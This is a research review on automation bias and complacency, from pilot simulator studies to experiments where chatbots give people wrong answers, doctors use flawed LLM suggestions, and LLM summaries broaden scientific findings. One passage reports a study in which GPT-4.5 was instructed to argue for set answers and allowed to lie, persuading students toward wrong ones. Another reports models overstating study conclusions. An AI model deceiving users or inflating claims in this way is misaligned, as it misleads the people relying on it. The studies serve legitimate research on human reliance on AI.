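Automation complacency, or checking automated systems too little, was mostly a suspicion about pilots until the early 1990s. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided what it describes as the first evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand. An automatic routine watched for faults in the aircraft's systems, and the participants had to catch the faults the routine missed.

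For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the faults it missed than people with the changing one. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch for faults. They caught them very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant.

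So participants were able to check the automation, but they did so less when they had other work and it behaved consistently. This may be a sensible way to divide attention, because an aircraft drifts off target as soon as the pilot neglects it, while neglecting a monitor that usually works has no visible effect until it misses something. The good results in the second experiment may not hold over longer periods, since each session lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display.

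Most people who use AI at work resemble the busy participants. An official with several cases to decide, for example, has work to do besides checking a summary for mistakes.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the errors of automation bias into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

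In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

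The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to mention six, and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the map and gauges were always right, so a glance at the instruments would have revealed every mistake.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
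|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid said nothing | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The unaided group received no instructions, so the 6.0 in the table is inferred from their total.

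Students with the aid did better overall than those without it. The unaided group did better on the events where the aid failed, which is the result emphasised in the published abstract. The aid's correct prompts led to about 11 more correct responses, and its failures led to about six fewer. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would have disappeared once it failed on roughly one event in five. This count treats all events as equally important, but if the aid failed during an engine fire, five extra correct responses to routine events would not make up for it.

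Students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it more than on instruments they knew to be perfect. Those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. These results are evidence against the idea that people follow machines only because they think them accurate, although the steering task also gave students a reason to save effort.

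### Complacency, bias and training

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had usually studied separately. They describe complacency as a problem of attention that occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one. Automation bias appears as errors of omission or commission in decisions people make with an imperfect aid. An official who stops checking summaries against the transcripts may be complacent even if every summary is accurate, but can make an automation-bias error only when a summary is wrong or incomplete.

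The two overlap, because people who do not look at the evidence will miss whatever the aid misses. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 philosophy article, calls this "weak" automation bias, in which people follow the system, or do nothing when it is silent, without looking at contrary evidence they could easily have consulted. In "strong" automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Putting the original document next to the AI's answer might reduce the weak kind but would do little about the strong kind. Skitka's results do not show which kind the students displayed, because a student who followed a wrong instruction may or may not have looked at the gauge.

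Expertise does not reliably protect people from over-relying on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Skitka mentions a simulator study in which crews of professional pilots showed automation bias.

Training and teamwork helped only a little in Skitka's second experiment. This time 144 students did the flight task, alone or in pairs, and all had the aid. Some were told they could check its instructions, and others were told they had to. A third group was also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

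Only learning about the errors helped. Students who had this training still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after the usual training and 3.31 among those who learned only that they must check. None of the measures significantly reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid gives no alert, they have to keep watching the instruments without a prompt. Working in pairs did not help either, though the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

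An AI summary can cause both kinds of error, by stating something false or by leaving something out. If Skitka's results also apply to AI summaries, warning people about AI errors would help mainly with false statements.

### When more automation makes failures worse

Researchers often divide the work automation can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In an asylum case, a tool might find the relevant passages, summarise them, recommend a decision, or issue the decision itself. The degree of automation (DOA) is higher when a system takes over later stages or leaves a person less to do within a stage.

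In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, a trade-off they named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but worsens performance when it fails. Their evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

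They ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with people's results. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People also tended to know less about what was going on when the system was more automated, though this result was weaker. The correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, not by how much, because the method counted every significant difference equally, whatever its size.

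The trade-off was strongest in six experiments where the more automated version also chose the action, while the less automated one only gathered or analysed information. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only some of the six measured it. The trade-off was probably stronger there because people who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. If so, an official who reads an AI summary and then decides should be less vulnerable to a failure than one who receives a recommendation. But people in these experiments had to take over when the automation broke down, and an official reading a summary that leaves something out would see no sign in it that they needed to step in.

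Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, so the trade-off might not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation made the crews more aware of the situation and no worse at dealing with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

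Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a failure in the plant rather than in the automation. The automation guided the crews through a procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve failed. Good guidance should help people deal with a broken valve. They add that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that automation left them less involved.

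The point about the valve is strong, because the trade-off is about what happens when the automation fails. But it only removes a piece of evidence against the trade-off, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

### What pilots forget

Bainbridge expected operators' hand skills and knowledge to decline, but studies of pilots suggest that some skills last much longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as remembering procedures and working out where the aircraft was.

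Airline pilots don't stop flying, but automation does much of the flying for them. Casner and colleagues studied whether this has a similar effect, using 16 working Boeing 747 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. In a full flight simulator at NASA, the pilots flew some stretches with the autopilot and others by hand, with or without a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. The researchers also had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, and made instruments fail with the automatic warnings switched off.

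The pilots mostly flew well by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 cases with the autopilot and in five of 48 when flying by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. They sometimes did worse with partial automation than with less. After breaking off a landing, they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle, and in two of 32 without the flight director.

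The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognising failed instruments. When they navigated by beacon, they missed an assigned altitude in five of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. All 16 had considerable training in this kind of navigation, but none still practised it.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using automation tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. The researchers conclude that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

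The experiment could not establish that conclusion. The researchers had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they inferred a loss of skill rather than measuring it. Pilots who were less interested in navigation might daydream more and might also have learned less to begin with. The 1971 study is better evidence that cognitive skills fade, because it tested the same people before and after the break, but those pilots had stopped flying altogether.

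The reassuring result about hand flying is also in dispute. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on manual landing approaches. Recent practice was a better predictor of fine control than total flying experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so they could have missed a small loss of precision. Both results could be true if pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but remain safe in ordinary conditions.

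Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010) found larger problems. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five was below the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate. Pilots must meet that standard to earn the certificate, so the result suggests that they had lost skill, but without an earlier test it does not show when or why. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled. People who overestimate their skills have little reason to practise, and they may discover the loss only when the automation fails.

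The contested fall in doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies without AI may reflect a similar loss of skill.

### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

People have long used other mental aids without obvious harm. Few people now think that literacy has made anyone less intelligent, although Plato objected that writing would weaken memory.

Calculators are the best-studied case. Two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), found that calculators improved students' skills. These meta-analyses cover more research than the studies of pilots and involve people who are still learning. However, Margondai and colleagues, who report the results, do not say whether the students could use calculators in the tests, so the gains may not reflect unaided performance.

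If calculators do no harm, that may be because they carry out the sum but the student still has to decide which sum will solve the problem. In the automation experiments, too, people coped better with failures when they still chose the actions themselves.

The evidence that search engines weaken memory is poor. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well if they expect to be able to look it up later, a finding now known as the Google effect. According to Margondai and colleagues, other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of it, including in a large 2018 project that repeated well-known social science experiments. Margondai and colleagues therefore mention the finding as part of the field's history and do not use it as evidence. The effect may still exist, but the original experiments cannot support claims about what chatbots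 do to memory.

Satellite navigation may be more harmful. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who habitually used it had worse spatial memory of a kind that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Their spatial memory also declined more steeply over three years. Following the same people over time makes it less likely that users simply had worse memory from the start. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use satellite navigation, so people whose sense of direction was already getting worse may have come to rely on it more.

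Unlike a calculator, satellite navigation chooses what to do and tells the driver when to turn. This may be why it seems to do more harm than a calculator, but researchers have studied too few tools in comparable ways to confirm the pattern.

### Whether the results apply to chatbots

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that chatbots are a new kind of automation because they cover all four stages at once, from gathering information to specifying an action. They point out that researchers established the classic effects, including the trade-off between routine performance and failure, with trained operators in limited areas of work. Chatbot users have no such training and ask about almost anything. Pak and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the old effects will persist, grow stronger or change form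 with chatbots.

Many of the "trained operators" in the experiments had little training. Skitka's students received instructions and two five-minute practice runs. They still had advantages that chatbot users usually lack, since they knew what a correct response was, which kinds of mistake the aid made, and which instruments they could trust completely. Yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness or contract may have no similarly reliable source to check the answer against, and checking it can take longer than getting it.

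Other differences could work in the user's favour. A pilot may have only seconds to respond when automation fails, while a chatbot user can often stop and check another source or ask someone else. A chatbot's reliability also varies from one question to the next, and participants in Parasuraman's experiment stayed more alert when reliability varied. But they were watching for faults in a simple system. A chatbot user who never learns that an answer was wrong has no reason to be more careful with the next one.

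## Experiments in which people receive wrong AI advice

People who ask a chatbot a question often never learn whether the answer was right, and a researcher watching them usually doesn't know either. Psychologists therefore ask questions with known answers and have the AI give wrong advice on some of them, so that they can measure how people respond to an error. Because they choose how often the AI is wrong, they can't measure how often AI advice leads people to make mistakes in ordinary life.

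### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave tested for cognitive surrender in experiments with 1,372 people. Each participant tried seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, which have a tempting wrong answer. In Study 1, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone, and another 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on the same page as the puzzles. They could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

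Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had access to a chatbot while solving puzzles and which of its answers were wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Because assignment was random, these differences show the effect of access, which raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong.

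Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, 11.7 points higher than people who worked alone. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, overall accuracy with it was roughly 51%, only five points higher than without it. People were overconfident by about 20 points when they worked alone and by about 26 points with the chatbot.

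### What the 80% figure counts

When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This rate overstates how often wrong advice misleads people.

Participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they asked for and followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles. The wrong answer was also the one many people give unaided. People without the chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving that answer. Someone who thinks of "10 cents", sees the same answer from the chatbot and types it has followed wrong advice, but might have typed it anyway. The 14-point fall excludes these cases because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who did not.

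That fall is an average over everyone with access, including people who never consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot affected people only on the puzzles where they consulted it, wrong advice lowered their scores on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), and right advice raised them by about 46 (25.2 ÷ 0.544). That assumption is plausible because people in Study 2 who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it.

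Shaw and Nave also report a large effect size for surrender, a Cohen's h of 0.81. Cohen's h measures the distance between two percentages and has roughly the same scale as Cohen's d. But they calculated it by comparing accuracy when the chatbot was right with accuracy when it was wrong, which combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. When each is compared with accuracy without a chatbot, h is about 0.52 for the benefit and 0.29 for the harm.

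### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. On that puzzle, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. On the others, where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, the time limit reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%.

Shaw and Nave describe an accurate chatbot as a buffer against time pressure. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than people working alone. But across all their experiments combined, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right, so an accurate chatbot improved people's results without reducing the effect of time pressure.

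Under the time limit, people followed 72.3% of the wrong advice they asked for, about the same as the 74.6% they followed without a limit. But hurried people who rejected wrong advice usually failed to find the right answer. In the pooled results, they rejected wrong advice and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, and rejected it but failed to solve the puzzle in 13.8%. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain some of these failures.

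In Study 3, some of the 450 online participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice. Since participants received payment and feedback together, the experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

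Payment and feedback also improved people's accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Wrong advice may therefore have harmed the paid group more, since people who try harder have more right answers to lose. Their accuracy was 18.7 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none, while the unpaid group's was 11.7 points lower. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, because each person tried only one puzzle without the chatbot.

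Participants in Study 3 also rated their confidence after every answer, before learning the result. Their average was 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it. People were more often right when they felt surer, but their confidence hardly differed between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong, so it was little help in detecting a bad answer.

People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, lost less accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. These are correlations, and such people may simply have been better at the puzzles.

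### How often the AI has to be right

The results of Study 1 also give a rough idea of how accurate an AI has to be before access to it helps. Let q be the share of puzzles for which the AI has the right answer. Average accuracy with access equals accuracy without it when:

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8

39.5q = 14.3, so q ≈ 0.36

Access to the AI therefore raised average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would have solved about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 95% if they had always asked it and followed its advice. With an AI that accurate, relying on it too little would reduce their accuracy far more than relying on it too much.

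The same calculation for Study 3 gives a higher break-even point for people who had payment and feedback:

| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

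People who do well alone need a more accurate AI to benefit from its advice. The paid group solved 64.2% of the puzzles without a chatbot and 63.3% with one that was right 53% of the time, so access gave them no overall benefit. Skilled professionals might need an AI that is right much more often than that, but we can't tell from these puzzles how much more.

The calculation assumes that people would rely on the AI equally whatever its accuracy, that all mistakes are equally serious, and that the AI's errors are always intuitively tempting. If the errors were less tempting, more people might notice them, but those who did not would more often be giving up a right answer.

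### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

Whether reliance stays the same depends on whether people find out that the AI was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and learned whether they were correct.

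Students learned from this feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them, one that was always right persuaded 80% of students in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, while one that was always wrong persuaded 56% in the first and 35% in the fourth. The fifth conversation was about a question that the student had felt especially unsure about, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of answers would have changed by chance, given how unsure the students were.

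Without feedback, students did not learn which advisers to trust. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues report that a consistently wrong adviser persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback, and a consistently right one 38%. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. The assumption behind the break-even calculation is therefore most realistic where nobody tells people that the AI was wrong. In those settings, people would keep relying on the AI whether it was usually right or usually wrong.

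The rates of persuasion may be unusually high because the AI adviser was instructed to win the argument by any means, and ordinary chatbots are not. But Jones and colleagues also warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, which may have lowered the rates.

Their fourth experiment also provides evidence on whether cognitive surrender is more than ordinary deference to advice. People followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were other participants who wrote their own arguments, so the AI's arguments may simply have been better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

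These results suggest that the content of advice matters more than whether people think it came from a machine. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer. A chatbot may be harder to resist than older automated aids because it can give reasons and reply to doubts, even when its answer is wrong.

### Giving up "I don't know"

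Shaw and Nave marked every answer right or wrong, so they could not tell whether AI makes people less willing to suspend judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could write "I don't know" or leave the box blank. Some could also ask an AI language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that people rarely describe online, and the model answered incorrectly almost every time.

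In Study 1a, participants asked the model directly. About a tenth of requests failed, so participants in the later experiments saw answers the model had already given. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they suspended judgment.

| Experiment | Suspended judgment: no AI | Suspended judgment: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
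|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people with access to the AI almost never suspended judgment. They also gave fewer right answers than people without it. The AI therefore led people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance, and led some to give up answers they would have got right.

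In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, while people with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. The confidence question may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI suspended judgment less often in this study than in the others.

Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI reduced how often people suspended judgment by about the same amount whether or not money was at stake. They had predicted that money would make people suspend judgment more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. In Studies 3 and 4, people with AI suspended judgment about six percentage points more often when money was at stake, but still far less often than people without AI.

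People were more careful with the advice when they had money at stake. In Study 2 they asked for it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without stakes, and in all three studies the stakes led people with AI to give more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to use it. The improvement fits that view, but even with stakes, people with AI were right only about half as often as people without it.

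At the rates in Study 2, a person with money at stake would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. Someone who wrote "I don't know" every time would lose nothing. So people answered too often even without AI, but the AI's advice made answering much more costly.

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without people requesting it, much like an AI overview above search results. When there were no stakes, suspended judgment fell from 35% to 1%, about as much as when people had to ask for the answer. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to consult an AI, so a company that shows AI answers by default could produce it in people who would never have asked.

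Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know it was. Someone who has found chatbots reliable could reasonably expect one to know the colour of a turtle in a film, and without stakes, wrong answers carried no penalty. Even with stakes, answering made sense for anyone who thought the AI was more likely to be right than wrong. People may have misjudged the AI's reliability on obscure details rather than lost the ability to recognise their own ignorance. Their high confidence in the answer may also have reflected their confidence in the AI.

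The choice of questions also limits the result. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. With advice from one of those models, some people would have replaced "I don't know" with a correct answer. None of the five experiments included an AI that was usually right, so they cannot show how often an AI has to be right to be worth using. They also don't show whether people using a reliable AI would be just as unwilling to suspend judgment on the few questions it gets wrong.

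### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Professionals know more than the participants in these experiments, so they might be better at spotting bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

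| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is with right suggestions, not with radiologists working alone, so these figures do not measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. Sánchez adds that no real AI produced the suggestions, that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

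A newer experiment did measure how well readers performed without AI. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, reports that Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham published it in July 2026. By the article's account, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Missing these cancers because the AI didn't mark them is an omission error, like that of the students who missed a gauge when their computer aid gave no alert. An AI summary that leaves out a decisive fact might have a similar effect.

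The test again contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the AI missed something in 14 of the 60 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. In a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening by two readers. Women without cancer were equally likely to get a correct all-clear in both groups. Both results can be true because an AI can lead readers to overlook the cancers it misses and still help them find more in total.

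### Doctors using a language model

The radiologists in these experiments received a rating or a mark on an image, but a language model can also suggest diagnoses and explain them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

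The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional sources and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the suggestions unchanged, and the other half received versions with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors given the unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed set. Only half of the flawed set contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably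 about twice the average.

The training did not fully protect the doctors from flawed AI suggestions. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. The trial also cannot show whether doctors who received flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done without AI, because every doctor had access to AI suggestions.

Another trial in Pakistan compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional sources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for 58 doctors, who again had AI training and worked through up to six written cases. The doctors with a language model averaged 71.4%, and those without one averaged 42.6%. The adjusted gain was 27.5 points, and time per case did not differ significantly.

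That gain is about twice the loss that Qazi and colleagues found when half the cases contained errors, so doctors given the flawed suggestions may still have done better than they would have without AI. The comparison is rough because the trials had different participants and doctors with unaltered AI scored much higher in one than in the other.

The benefit does not appear in every group of doctors. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored much higher in this trial than in the Pakistani one, which may have left less room for improvement. The doctors in Pakistan had also learned how to use a language model.

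*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports the same split within a single study. A language model's suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced physicians but not by specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. As with the puzzles, people who do worse alone have more to gain from good advice. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that less experienced people are also worse at resisting bad advice, so the doctors who benefit most from accurate AI advice may also be the most vulnerable to its errors.

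### When a person and an AI together beat both

In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses occurred when people made decisions, while people who created something, such as a text, gained more from working with an AI.

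Shaw and Nave's results suggest why. People outperform the AI only when the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they reject. In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If they rejected advice at the same rates from an AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases, they would correct at most two of its ten errors and reject six or seven of its 90 right answers, so they would get about 85 right.

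At those rejection rates, people could be more accurate than the AI only if it was right less than about 73% of the time. With payment and feedback, this threshold rises to about 84%, because people became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one.

In newer trials, language models working alone also scored higher than doctors who could use them. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, well above the doctors who could use it. In the Pakistani trial that included doctors without AI, the language model alone beat the doctors who used it by 11.5 points. However, the models worked from written cases in which someone had already gathered and selected the relevant facts. A doctor with a real patient has to find those facts, and these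 scores don't measure how well a model would do that.

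## Experiments in which people learn or decide from AI summaries

In most experiments with wrong advice, the AI recommends an answer that is either right or wrong. A summary can also do harm by leaving out or distorting something the decision depends on. Even an accurate and complete summary may do harm if it spares readers the work of finding, comparing and connecting facts, because people come to understand a subject by doing that work.

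More capable AI should write summaries with fewer omissions and distortions. But readers would still skip the work of reading the original, and they might skip more of it, since a good summary gives them less reason to open the original.

### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined whether language models keep the limits scientists usually place on their conclusions, which cover only the people they studied and the conditions they tested. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, most of them from leading science and medical journals. They counted a summary as too broad if it turned a result about particular patients into a claim about patients in general, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into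 a recommendation, when the original did none of these.

According to one abstract, for example, either of two once-weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo comparison, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

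Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 80 had only limited conclusions. The newer models broadened many of them:

| Model | Broadened, after a simple request for a summary | Broadened, after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 | not tested |
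| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies usually made the claims in its summaries broader, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may learn to give confident, widely applicable answers because the people who rate answers during training prefer them, but they did not test this explanation.

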